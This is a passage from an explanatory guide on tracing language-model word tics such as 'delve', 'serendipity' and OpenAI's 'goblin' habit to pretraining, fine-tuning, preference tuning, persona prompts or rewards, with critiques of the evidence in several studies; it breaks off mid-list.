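The argument also doesn't cover words that both models overuse. If both use a word ten times as often as people do, its tokenization could be part of the reason. Testing that directly would require comparing them with a model that has a different tokenizer but otherwise similar training, and few such pairs exist.

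Before relying on the argument, the investigator should confirm that the tokenizers are identical. Rakuten 7B, for example, builds on a Mistral model but extends the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 48,000 to handle Japanese. Comparing the vocabularies and merge lists takes a few minutes, as does running both tokenizers on a few hundred sample texts.

Developers often reserve tokens for chat markers in the vocabulary but use them only in post-training. These tokens are under-trained in the base model, so a prompt in the chat format could make it behave strangely and exaggerate the difference between the base and post-trained models. Scoring the same plain text with both models, without chat markers, avoids this.

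## Comparing training stages to find a learned preference

The checks so far mostly rule out causes outside the weights. Researchers can find positive evidence for a learned preference by comparing a model with an earlier *checkpoint*, a copy of its weights that the developer saved before a later stage of training. If a word's probability rises between two checkpoints while the prompts, tokenizer and decoding settings stay the same, the training between them raised it.

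Because training changes tokens' scores, the natural unit for the rise is the change in log-odds. If the word's probability is p₁ at the earlier checkpoint and p₂ at the later one, then

shift = ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))

By this measure, a rise from 0.1% to 1% is a shift of 2.3, while a rise from 50% to 60% is only 0.4.

### ChatGPT's favourite words and Llama 2

Juzek and Ward made an early comparison of this kind in 2024, while trying to explain why ChatGPT overused "delve". To list overused words, they analyzed 26.7 million biomedical abstracts from PubMed and found about 7,300 words that had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. They kept the 50 words with the largest increases after discarding those, such as "omicron", whose rise had an obvious explanation. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries.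 Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals.

Their six main explanations were the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data, the model's architecture, the choice of algorithms (including the tokenizer), the scientific genre of the request and human feedback. The pretraining data seemed an unlikely source, because "delves" occurred 183 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts but at most 3.2 times in any of four large collections of human text. Those collections are only stand-ins for ChatGPT's real training data, which OpenAI hasn't published.

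Juzek and Ward also tested a popular theory that "delve" comes from Nigerian English, or another variety spoken by the people who rate answers for AI companies. None of the 21 words was especially common in any variety. But most of their samples contained only about a million words, so a word as rare as "delves" might appear once or not at all. The test could easily have missed a real difference.

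OpenAI hasn't released ChatGPT's base model, so Juzek and Ward used Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They gave its 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions the same human and ChatGPT abstracts and calculated each model's per-word entropy, which they describe as how "surprised" the model is by the text.

| Text | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 |
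| ChatGPT minus human | +0.017 | −0.165 |

The chat model's figures are lower for both kinds of text, which could mean that post-training made its predictions more confident in general. The change in the gap between the two kinds of text is more informative. Entropy was 0.017 higher on ChatGPT's abstracts than on human ones for the base model, but 0.165 lower for the chat model, so it fell by 0.182 more on ChatGPT's abstracts. The same calculation gives a smaller change for the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 (0.075) and Llama 3.1 (0.062).

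The result provides very little information about "delve". The 21 words make up about 1,100 of every million words in ChatGPT's abstracts. If the figures are average surprisals (−ln p for each word) and post-training made each of the 21 words a thousand times as likely, the average would fall by 0.0011 × ln(1000), or 0.008, which is about 4% of the change. Nearly all of the change must come from other features of ChatGPT's prose. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that they can't attribute the difference to the 21 words.

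It is also unclear what the figures measure. Juzek and Ward print the formula

H = −(1/L) Σ p(xᵢ) log p(xᵢ)

If the sum runs over the words of the text, this multiplies each word's surprisal by its probability. A word with a probability of 0.001 would then add less than a word with a probability of 0.5, even though it is more surprising, and the average could not exceed 0.37 (0.53 with logarithms to base 2). The reported figures are higher than that, so they are probably either plain average surprisals or the average entropy over all possible next tokens. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is at each point, whichever word comes next, so it would be even weaker evidence about particular words.

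### Counting words before and after post-training

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, ran a more direct test by counting words in text written by the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B. They cut each of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had both versions continue from the first half. GPT-4o then removed repetition loops and comments such as "Certainly, here is", which left 2.3 million words from the base model and 2.2 million from Instruct. Software labelled each word's part of speech and grouped its inflected forms, so that "delve" and "delves" counted together.

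| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |

Instruct used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did in the real second halves of the abstracts. The 814 included 28 of the 32 words that earlier research had linked to language models. This is good evidence that post-training increased the use of many familiar tics. It is much better evidence than the Llama 2 figures because the comparison measures how often the words themselves were used.

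Small changes in word counts can greatly change these percentages, though. Of the 19 words in the published list of largest increases, 14 have a rate of 0.6 per million in the base model's text, which is about one occurrence in a collection of this size. If the base model had used "nuanced" one more time, the word's increase would have been halved to about 4,100%.

"Radar" looks like a false positive. Juzek and Ward found that several abstracts in their sample were about radar, and that Instruct stayed on the subject in its continuations while the base model didn't. Post-training caused this difference by making the model better at staying on topic, not by giving it a preference for the word. Other words near the top of the list, such as "theanine" (a compound found in tea), "staffing" and "flake", probably have similar explanations. Counting only continuations of abstracts that didn't already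 contain the word would remove most of these cases, as would *Antislop*'s three-prompt rule.

### Whether people prefer the words

A word could spread through post-training because raters favour answers that contain it. Juzek and Ward tested this in their 2024 study by showing pairs of abstracts to 201 people in India. The 607 relevant ratings showed no significant preference for abstracts with the 21 words. When "delve" was in the first sentence, people preferred the version without such words about 58% of the time. Juzek and Ward suspected that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. They had also forced ChatGPT to include the words, which may have made those abstracts worse.

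Their 2025 experiment avoided forcing words into the text. They gave each word w a score based on its increase between the two Llama models:

score(w) = (1/1000) × 100 × (Instruct rate − base rate) / base rate

An abstract's score is the sum of its words' scores. "Nuanced" scores 8.3 and "of" about 0.002. Llama Instruct generated 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. Juzek and Ward discarded versions that were the wrong length or contained one of the original 21 words. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring remaining versions of each abstract and kept the 30 pairs with the largest score gaps. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2, less than the score of a single "nuanced", and the low-scoring ones averaged 1.7.

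The researchers recruited 400 people from countries such as Nigeria, Kenya and the Philippines, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Nearly half failed attention checks, rushed or dropped out. The rest provided 4,039 ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the high-scoring version over the low-scoring one.

If people had no preference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, according to a chi-square test. But the test treats the ratings as independent, although they all came from about 210 people judging the same 30 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for repeated ratings by the same people and of the same pairs. The z-score they report for it (33.2) tests whether the share differs from zero, but the relevant comparison is with 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of 0.524/33.2, or 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard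 errors above an even split. The preference may be real, but it could also be due to chance.

The results for "nuanced" don't fit the theory well. People chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs, even though "nuanced" had the largest increase of any word. Juzek and Ward suggest that participants may have recognized it as an AI word. If so, raters might have liked it more when Meta trained the model. Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test.

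Even a firmly established preference of 52.4% wouldn't show how much of the overuse it caused. In the standard theory of preference tuning, each answer has a reward, and a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.524/0.476), or 0.096. Training tries to raise the reward while keeping the model close to its earlier version. At the theoretical optimum, it multiplies the odds of the preferred answer against the other by

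exp(reward difference / β)

where β is a setting that controls how strongly training discourages change. With β at 0.1 the odds rise by a factor of 2.6. With β at 0.02 they rise by a factor of about 120. "Nuanced" became 84 times as common, so the same human preference could account for almost none of that increase or for all of it. The versions in each pair also differed in several words, and the experiment can't divide the preference among them.

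### Other differences between the two models

Juzek and Ward argue that human feedback is the most plausible cause of the difference between the base and Instruct models. They count any training on preferences as human feedback, with or without reinforcement learning. Instruct also went through instruction tuning, training to use tools, and safety training. Juzek and Ward say that none of these is known to cause overuse, but the example answers in instruction tuning are an obvious possible cause. Comparing the first and last checkpoints measures the effect of post-training as a whole and can't separate the effects of its parts.

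The prompt may also have affected the models differently. It began "Continue the following academic article", which Instruct would follow as an instruction. The base model would treat the same line as the start of a document and might continue it in another genre. Some of the difference in vocabulary could then reflect a difference in genre.

The clean-up may also have introduced errors. GPT-4o was meant to delete unwanted text, but it may have reworded some passages too, and it has its own word tics. Juzek and Ward's 2024 study found "underscore" 1,365 times per million words in abstracts by the smaller GPT-4o-mini, compared with 18 in abstracts by ChatGPT-3.5. An investigator can check for rewording by confirming that every cleaned passage appears word for word in the original output.

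### Scoring the same text with both models

Fixed-text scoring avoids most of these problems because neither model writes anything. The investigator scores the same human texts with both models and compares the word's expected number of uses under each. The topics, the lengths and normally the tokenizer are identical, and there are no loops or comments to remove.

The expected number may still rise because post-training made the model more confident in general. Comparing the word with its alternatives helps to separate the two effects. Suppose that after "This study" the models give these probabilities:

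| Next word | Base | Post-trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| examines | 4% | 6% | 1.5 |
| delves | 0.05% | 1% | 20 |

"Delves" has gained on "examines" by a factor of 20/1.5, or about 13. This is a difference of differences like the one in the Llama 2 results, but here it concerns the word itself. General sharpening can't explain the gain because, like a lower temperature, it would have widened the gap between the two words, and the gap instead shrank from 80:1 to 6:1.

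A post-trained model may favour a word only when it answers as an assistant, so scoring ordinary prose could understate the preference. But the base model may handle chat markers poorly, so a plain frame with the labels "Question" and "Answer" is usually a fair compromise. It is best to score both models on ordinary prose and in this frame, then score the post-trained model again with its own chat template.

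If the word's probability is high only with the chat template, a useful comparison requires an earlier post-trained checkpoint rather than the base model, because that checkpoint has already been trained on the template.

### Blaming the wrong stage in 2022

A sound comparison of two models can easily lead to the wrong conclusion about which training stage caused a difference, as happened in 2022. A researcher writing as Janus noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 repeatedly gave nearly the same answers, and compared it with the base model, davinci, in the essay *Mysteries of mode collapse*. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there was no one answer, often with a probability above 99% for each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002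 strongly preferred 97.

Janus also tested whether a higher temperature would restore the variety. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the answers became nonsense before they became more varied, so a lower effective temperature was a poor explanation for the change. The two models also ranked the numbers differently, and changing the temperature alone can't alter the ranking at a single position.

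The essay's original title attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Janus discussed the behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody corrected this assumption. Janus later learned from several sources that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had said only that it used a "similar but slightly different" method with the same human feedback data, and it later explained that this was supervised fine-tuning on answers that people had written or given the top rating.

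A follow-up essay, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found the effect stronger in text-davinci-002 than in an OpenAI model that did have RLHF. In some cases, models with RLHF gave more varied output than base models.

Janus's observations still held after the correction, because they didn't depend on how OpenAI had trained the model. Human taste may have contributed, since raters chose many of the answers that text-davinci-002 learned to imitate. But their ratings influenced the model through supervised fine-tuning, and it had no reinforcement learning stage that could have been the cause.

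### Open models with intermediate checkpoints

Some developers now publish a checkpoint after each training stage, so investigators can check where a model learned a word preference instead of guessing. The stages are usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a form of preference tuning called direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning (RL). Two studies from 2026 track particular words across these stages in OLMo models.

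In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to pick any word, and 46% of their answers were "serendipity". He then asked each checkpoint of OLMo 3.1 32B the same question about 200 times. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports how often the smaller OLMo 3 7B picked "pesto" when asked to choose a sauce.

| Word | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
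| "serendipity" (OLMo 3.1 32B) | 0% | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| "pesto" (OLMo 3 7B) | 5% | 27% | 67% | Not given |

In the first case, supervised fine-tuning introduced the preference and the later stages mostly removed it. Comparing only the base and final models would show a rise from 0% to 2%, which could be chance with 200 answers from each, and would miss the stage that made "serendipity" the model's most common answer. The result also varies between models. OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B never produced the word in 50 attempts at any stage.

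Both SFT and DPO made "pesto" more likely. DPO added more percentage points (40 against 22), but SFT produced a slightly larger shift in log-odds (1.9 against 1.7). Which stage seems to have contributed more can therefore depend on the scale, so an investigator should report the probabilities themselves. The base model chose ketchup 72% of the time, but by the end of DPO this had fallen to 6%, so training replaced a preference for ketchup with one for pesto.

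Parikh also asked each checkpoint for a one-word example from each of 96 categories, such as trees or tools, and counted how often it gave the answer most common among the 105 models. For OLMo 3.1 32B, this share rose from 23% to 54% with supervised fine-tuning, partly because the model learned to answer at all, and changed little after that.

To remove that effect, he read the probabilities directly and compared only the few most popular answers in each category. The base model already ranked the most popular answer first in 68% of categories. Supervised fine-tuning left that figure unchanged but raised the answer's share of the probability from 44% to 58%. On these questions, fine-tuning mainly strengthened preferences that the base model already had, although the sampled answers alone would have made it look as if fine-tuning had created them.

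Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, tracked a longer phrase, the Mandarin construction "not X, but Y". They gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to 12 checkpoints from five model families, using a neutral question-and-answer frame for the base models and each model's own chat template, without a system prompt, for the others. The construction became more frequent in all seven transitions between training stages that they could measure, five from base to SFT and two from SFT to DPO. In Tülu 3, the move from SFT to DPO added 0.154 uses per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.019 from base to SFT.

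That consistency partly depends on which answers are counted. When Peng and colleagues left out answers that hit the length limit, the rise from base to SFT in OLMo 2 became a fall. Much of the figure for MiMo came from concentrated repetition. As with repetition loops, a few long or repetitive answers can determine the result, so it helps to calculate the change both with and without them.

A phrase can become more common between training stages without the later model overusing it. Human writers in the comparison texts used the construction 0.94 times per 10,000 Chinese characters. Training increased its use in the open models, but ten of the 12 checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times, while five commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. To call a word a learned tic, an investigator needs to show both that its use rose during training and that it exceeds a suitable human baseline.

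The conditions, including the serving software, also have to be the same at every stage. Parikh measured how far each model's answers in the 96 categories departed from those of the other models. The final version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 3.57 bits when he ran it locally in an 8-bit format and 1.90 bits through a commercial service. That gap is several times larger than any change between SFT and RL in the models he tested. A researcher who compares a downloaded base model with a hosted final version could therefore mistake a difference in serving for an effect of training.

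If a developer hasn't published the stages separately, comparing two releases built on the same base model is a weaker substitute. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 both descend from the V3 base, without a separate pretraining run in between. Their most common answers differed in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories. Later training must account for much of that difference, but DeepSeek changed too much between the releases for us to tell which part of that training was responsible.

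### From a stage to its data

After a comparison identifies the stage that introduced the preference, researchers still have to use training-data attribution to find the examples or rewards responsible. The same studies show why this is hard.

Parikh found "serendipity" in 395 of OLMo's 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of these involve a made-up tool that returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" most often, 21 times. This is a promising lead, but he calls it correlational. To test the link directly, he proposes training a base model with and without the synthetic examples that contain the word.

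A preference can also grow with almost no explicit examples in the training data. *How Language Models Learn Taste* reports a search of 260,000 answer pairs in OLMo 3's preference data for brands the model came to favour. In response to requests for recommendations, preferred answers named the model's favourite brand three times and rejected answers named it once. The model might still have learned the preference from indirect associations elsewhere in the data, which a search for brand names wouldn't find.

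When preference data do contain examples of a construction, a difference in its frequency between preferred and rejected answers can come from other differences between those answers. In OLMo 2's preference data, the Mandarin construction appeared in 253 preferred answers and 200 rejected ones. After Peng and colleagues adjusted for length and the proportion of Chinese text, the odds ratio was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.29), so the data are compatible with no direct preference for the construction.

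*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which studies a similar English construction, points out that preference data compare whole responses and so can't isolate one clause. It proposes instead giving a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) the same text with and without that clause. Deleting the clause also shortens the text, so a third version replaces it with a neutral clause of the same length. A higher score for the original than for the third version would show that the reward model favours the construction. Measuring how much this changes what the language model writes would still require retraining.

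## Prompt and training acting together in OpenAI's goblin case

In OpenAI's goblin case, a playful persona prompt and a training reward both encouraged the same word, and they seem to have strengthened each other's effect. When this happens, removing the prompt or comparing checkpoints can mislead if done alone, because each tests only one possible cause of the word tic.

### Four conditions instead of two

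To separate a prompt's effect from that of training, an investigator needs counts of the word from an earlier and a later checkpoint, each with and without the prompt. The requests, decoding settings and serving software should be the same in all four conditions. In an invented example, the word's frequency triples from the earlier checkpoint to the later one, both with and without the prompt.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Ratio | Difference |
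|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona prompt | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 | 0.2 points |
| Persona prompt | 2% | 6% | 3 | 4 points |

Two causes *interact* when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. There are two common ways to measure this:

relative interaction = (6 / 2) / (0.3 / 0.1) = 1

absolute interaction = (6 − 2) − (0.3 − 0.1) = 3.8 percentage points

No interaction corresponds to a value of 1 on the relative scale and 0 on the absolute scale. Training and the prompt work independently on the relative scale, because training multiplies the incidence by 3 with or without the prompt, and the prompt multiplies it by 20 at either checkpoint. They interact strongly on the absolute scale, because training adds 20 times as many percentage points when the prompt is present.

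The relative scale is closer to what happens inside the model. If training adds 1.1 to a word's score in every context, the word's odds roughly triple in all of them, since exp(1.1) ≈ 3. Someone looking only at percentage points would see a large change under the persona and almost none elsewhere, and might conclude that training had affected only the persona.

Users notice the absolute rate, since six responses in a hundred are much easier to spot than three in a thousand. But the total increase also depends on how many people choose the persona. Suppose the persona accounts for 2.5% of responses. Then, for every million responses overall, the later checkpoint produces about 1,000 extra responses containing the word with the persona and 1,950 without it, so most of the increase occurs in responses that don't use the persona.

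The absolute scale also makes training's share of the excess depend on which change is counted first. The incidence rises by 5.9 points between the earlier checkpoint without the prompt and the later one with it. If training is counted first, it adds 0.2 points and the prompt adds 5.7. If the prompt is counted first, it adds 1.9 points and training adds 4. Training therefore accounts for either 3% or 68% of the rise. On the relative scale the order doesn't matter, because training multiplies the incidence by 3 and the prompt multiplies it by 20, which gives a sixtyfold increase either way.

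In small samples, a rise that occurs with and without the persona prompt can appear to occur only with it. Detecting the rise takes about 370 responses per checkpoint with the prompt but about 7,800 without it. A researcher who collected 500 responses in each condition would probably find the rise only with the prompt.

If the incidence without the prompt had stayed at 0.1%, the relative interaction would be 3, and training would have taught the model to use the word mainly when the persona was present. The two-by-two design can distinguish this pattern from a rise both with and without the prompt. A prompt-removal test on the later checkpoint alone would show a large drop in either case.

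### From user complaints to the Nerdy persona

OpenAI began investigating in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in a check for verbal tics. They found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more common. These figures describe the product as a whole, so the increases could have come from new weights, different instructions, longer answers or a change in what people asked.

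OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started earlier. Ace Linguist (2026), a blogger who searched old ChatGPT conversations, traces the two words back to GPT-4o. The blogger had assumed that OpenAI was deliberately imitating the humour of Tumblr, where users call themselves goblins. One person's conversations can't establish how common the words were, but if they were already part of the model's style, later training would have amplified them.

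The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. In a forum thread titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, one user reported seeing "goblin" or "gremlin" in almost every conversation, including three uses of "goblin" in four messages, one of them in the phrase "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". Those three uses come from one conversation, so they aren't independent evidence.

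OpenAI then found that the words were concentrated among users who had selected Nerdy, one of the personalities in ChatGPT's settings. The system prompt for Nerdy described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told the model to undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI published only part of the prompt, and that part doesn't mention goblins or any other creature. It could therefore have encouraged the words only indirectly, much as the pirate persona encouraged "hearties".

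Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained 33.3% of the mentions, so the number of mentions per response was higher under Nerdy by a factor of

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 78

OpenAI reasonably argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly. But the concentration of goblin mentions under the Nerdy prompt doesn't by itself show whether the prompt or the training was responsible. Any model might mention more goblins if told to be playful and nerdy. People who choose a nerdy persona may also ask more often about fantasy games, where goblins are appropriate. Sending the same requests with and without the Nerdy prompt would remove that difference between users.

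The factor of 78 is also based on mentions, and a response can contain several. If Nerdy responses that mentioned goblins did so twice on average, and other responses that mentioned them did so once, a Nerdy response would be only 39 times as likely to mention goblins at all.

### Training with and without the prompt

OpenAI then tracked both words during training, in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. It reports that mentions rose with the prompt and by "nearly the same relative proportion" without it. This is the two-by-two design with more than two checkpoints. It is the best evidence in the report that training changed the model's general use of the words, because the prompt alone can't explain a rise in samples that lacked it.

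OpenAI's text doesn't include the underlying rates. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is the same relative increase as one from 2% to 6%, so goblins could have stayed rare outside the Nerdy persona despite the parallel rise. If the rates rose in proportion throughout training, the Nerdy prompt multiplied the rate by the same factor at the start as at the end. Training would then have made goblins more common everywhere, while the prompt caused the gap between Nerdy and the rest.

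The likely source of the increase was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the outputs with these words.

This comparison is a form of training-data attribution, because it concerns which part of training taught the model the word. Comparing outputs for the same task keeps the subject fixed, but it doesn't isolate the word's effect on the reward, because a playful answer is more likely both to contain the word "goblin" and to be rewarded for playfulness. Scoring each output again with only that word replaced would show how much of the reward came from the word itself.

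The strength of the 76.2% figure as evidence also depends on the number of datasets, which OpenAI doesn't state in its text. The smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with 16 favouring the creature words. If the reward had no tendency either way and the datasets were independent, 16 or more would favour the creature words only 1.3% of the time. But OpenAI noticed this reward because it stood out from others, and the more rewards it examined, the more likely one was to stand out by chance.

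OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It infers that the habit spread to other contexts, and describes a feedback loop that could have strengthened it. In this loop, the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Some of its answers are then used as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learns the word again from its own output. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". This is consistent with the loop, but it is weak evidence without a comparison of frequencies.

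OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, then used creature words less often. The withdrawal was in effect a prompt-removal test on live traffic. Based on the figures above, total goblin mentions would have fallen by about 66% if the rate for former Nerdy users had dropped to that of everyone else. OpenAI attributes the fall to the withdrawal, but doesn't state in its text how large the fall was or whether anything else about the model changed that week.

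The habit returned in GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality. It still used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, so the persona prompt wasn't necessary for the overuse. OpenAI says it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. The two models must have differed in many other ways, so this comparison suggests that the later training as a whole caused the increase but can't isolate the effect of the Nerdy reward.

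| Finding | Separates causes or attributes the tic? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 | Neither | The word became more common |
| Nerdy produced 66.7% of mentions | Separates causes, in part | The persona or its users matter |
| Mentions rose in training with and without the prompt | Separates causes | Training raised the word beyond the persona |
| Mentions fell when Nerdy ended | Separates causes | The persona contributed in GPT-5.4 |
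| Mentions rose again in GPT-5.5 | Separates causes | The overuse doesn't require the persona |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Attributes the tic | The reward is a likely source |
| Fine-tuning data contained creature words | Attributes the tic | Reused answers may have reinforced it |

### The instruction in Codex

When OpenAI's employees tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed the goblins, and the company added an instruction against them. The instruction, as Willison quotes it, also names gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI had identified the last four as further tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

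The instruction alone didn't prove that the model had a tic. Before OpenAI explained it, some people suspected that it was a joke, or that an overcautious prompt writer had added it without knowing that engineers have long blamed mysterious faults on gremlins. Gizmodo reports that Nick Pash, who works on Codex, partly confirmed a user's account of the problem and denied that the instruction was a marketing gimmick.

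The ban adds a third factor to the design, so testing two models with and without a persona, and with and without the ban, requires eight conditions.

OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the ban. It copies GPT-5.5's standard instructions, deletes every line that contains "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest. Anyone with access can run the same coding tasks with and without the ban and compare the counts. They should read the deleted lines first, because any other instructions on them would be removed too.

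### Conflicting figures for the default personality

Secondary reports disagree on whether goblins became more common under ChatGPT's default personality, which most users never change. *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* states that mentions fell by 3.2% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Jeremy Laird of PC Gamer reports a 64% rise, based on a chart in OpenAI's report.

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 |
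|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% or −3.2% |
| Professional | −7% |
| Efficient | A fall of unstated size |

OpenAI's text contains neither figure for the default personality, so they can only be checked against the chart. Laird's reading seems more reliable. He lists several personalities in order and reports that only Efficient and Professional fell, which rules out a fall under Default. *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* also credits OpenAI with a comparison of pretraining data that its report doesn't contain. The −3.2% may be the figure for Efficient, read under the wrong label, but that is a guess.

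Even a 64% rise under Default is hard to reconcile with the parallel rise in training. In production, mentions became about 40 times as common under Nerdy (a 3,881% increase) but only 1.64 times as common under Default, so they clearly didn't rise in the same proportion. The order of the other personalities suggests that the habit spread most to those that resemble Nerdy, such as Quirky, and hardly at all to businesslike ones.

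The production figures also imply a different role for the prompt. Suppose that the 78-fold gap describes GPT-5.4 and that responses outside Nerdy behave like Default. The gap in GPT-5.2 would then have been

78 / (39.8 / 1.64) = 3.2

With the −3.2% figure, it would have been 1.9. Either way, the Nerdy prompt would have had a modest effect on the older model and a very large one on the newer one. On this reading, training created most of the gap by making the model mention goblins in response to the prompt. If mentions had risen in parallel, the gap would have been about 78 in both models. The calculation is rough because Quirky and Friendly also contribute mentions and OpenAI doesn't say which models the 66.7% covers.

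The two findings measure different things, so both could be accurate. OpenAI tracked the parallel rise in samples taken during training, which didn't necessarily start from GPT-5.2. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI compares the model with GPT-5.2 Thinking, but successive releases aren't necessarily checkpoints of a single training run. The samples without the Nerdy prompt may also have lacked the default personality's instructions, which could suppress playful language. Later training may have weakened the habit under Default, and the Nerdy prompt may have changed between the two releases.

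Legitimate mentions could also hide a large relative rise in the tic. People ask ChatGPT about fantasy novels and games, and the answers need the word "goblin". Suppose that 1.6% of the default personality's uses of "goblin" in GPT-5.2 were tics. If the tics became 40 times as common and the legitimate uses stayed the same, the total would rise by roughly Laird's figure of 64%, and around 40% of all uses under Default would be tics.

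The same argument can't explain a fall of 3.2% unless legitimate mentions also became less common, perhaps because people asked about other things. Annotating a sample of responses from each model would test this directly. OpenAI evidently judged whether uses of "frog" were legitimate, but it doesn't report how many mentions of goblins were unwarranted under each personality.

### An outside test that found few goblins

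*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong forum post, describes a quick test done while people were still guessing at the cause. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that a few human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had amplified that preference. Others blamed heavy training on code, since programmers often call strange bugs cursed.

The post's author asked five models four short questions through OpenAI's API, with reasoning set to high. Each model answered each question ten times without a system prompt and ten times with the Codex prompt. The table shows, for three of the questions, how many of the ten answers without a system prompt contained "goblin".

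| Question | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a creature that starts with G | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Favourite word that starts with g and ends with n | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| What would you discuss about fantasy and adventure? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" to the first question all ten times and "garden" to the second nine times. The author concluded that the evidence went against a training artifact, which should have shown up in these answers. The author leaned slightly towards another explanation, a weak state that coding personas sometimes trigger.

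The test is too small to support that conclusion. Even if GPT-5.5 included "goblin" in 6% of comparable responses, a sample of ten would contain no "goblin" 54% of the time.

A larger sample of the same questions might not have helped. OpenAI describes a habit of using creatures as metaphors, such as calling a bug a little goblin. A request to name an animal provides no opportunity for a metaphor, and a one-word answer gives the model only one chance to say "goblin", while a 500-word explanation of a software fault gives it hundreds. The questions also seem to measure something else, since GPT-5.2 gave the most goblin answers, but OpenAI saw the larger increases in GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

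The test also left out the Nerdy prompt, under which the habit was strongest. Its only system prompt was the one from Codex, which combines a coding persona with the ban on goblins. If the persona encouraged the word and the ban suppressed it, the two effects could cancel out. Testing the author's theory about coding personas would require running the Codex prompt without the ban.

The fourth question was whether goblins are good or bad. GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt. A prompt can evidently reverse a model's answer about goblins, but this is little evidence of how often the model mentions them without being asked about them.

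One reader used the web app's custom instructions to ask GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour, and it mentioned goblins. After the reader said they liked this, goblins and tiny hats appeared in every other turn. The instruction and the conversation history may both have contributed, so a better test would start a new conversation each time and ask for humour in only some of them.

A later commenter on the post links to OpenAI's report and says Scott Alexander was right. He was right that a quirk of training had favoured the imagery, but OpenAI attributes this to the Nerdy reward and doesn't say whether human raters influenced the reward's scores.

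### Checks that OpenAI hasn't published

There is no known independent verification of OpenAI's account. Press coverage such as The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* repeats the company's findings without testing them. The closest thing to outside evidence is a plot that *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* mentions from LM Arena, a site where people compare models. LM Arena said its traffic confirmed the phenomenon and that it gave the models no instruction against goblins. This supports the claim that creature words rose outside OpenAI's own products, but it isn't evidence about the Nerdy reward.

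OpenAI's text doesn't include response counts, absolute rates, confidence intervals or decoding settings. It also doesn't describe any of these tests:

- the same requests sent to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each with and without an identical Nerdy prompt
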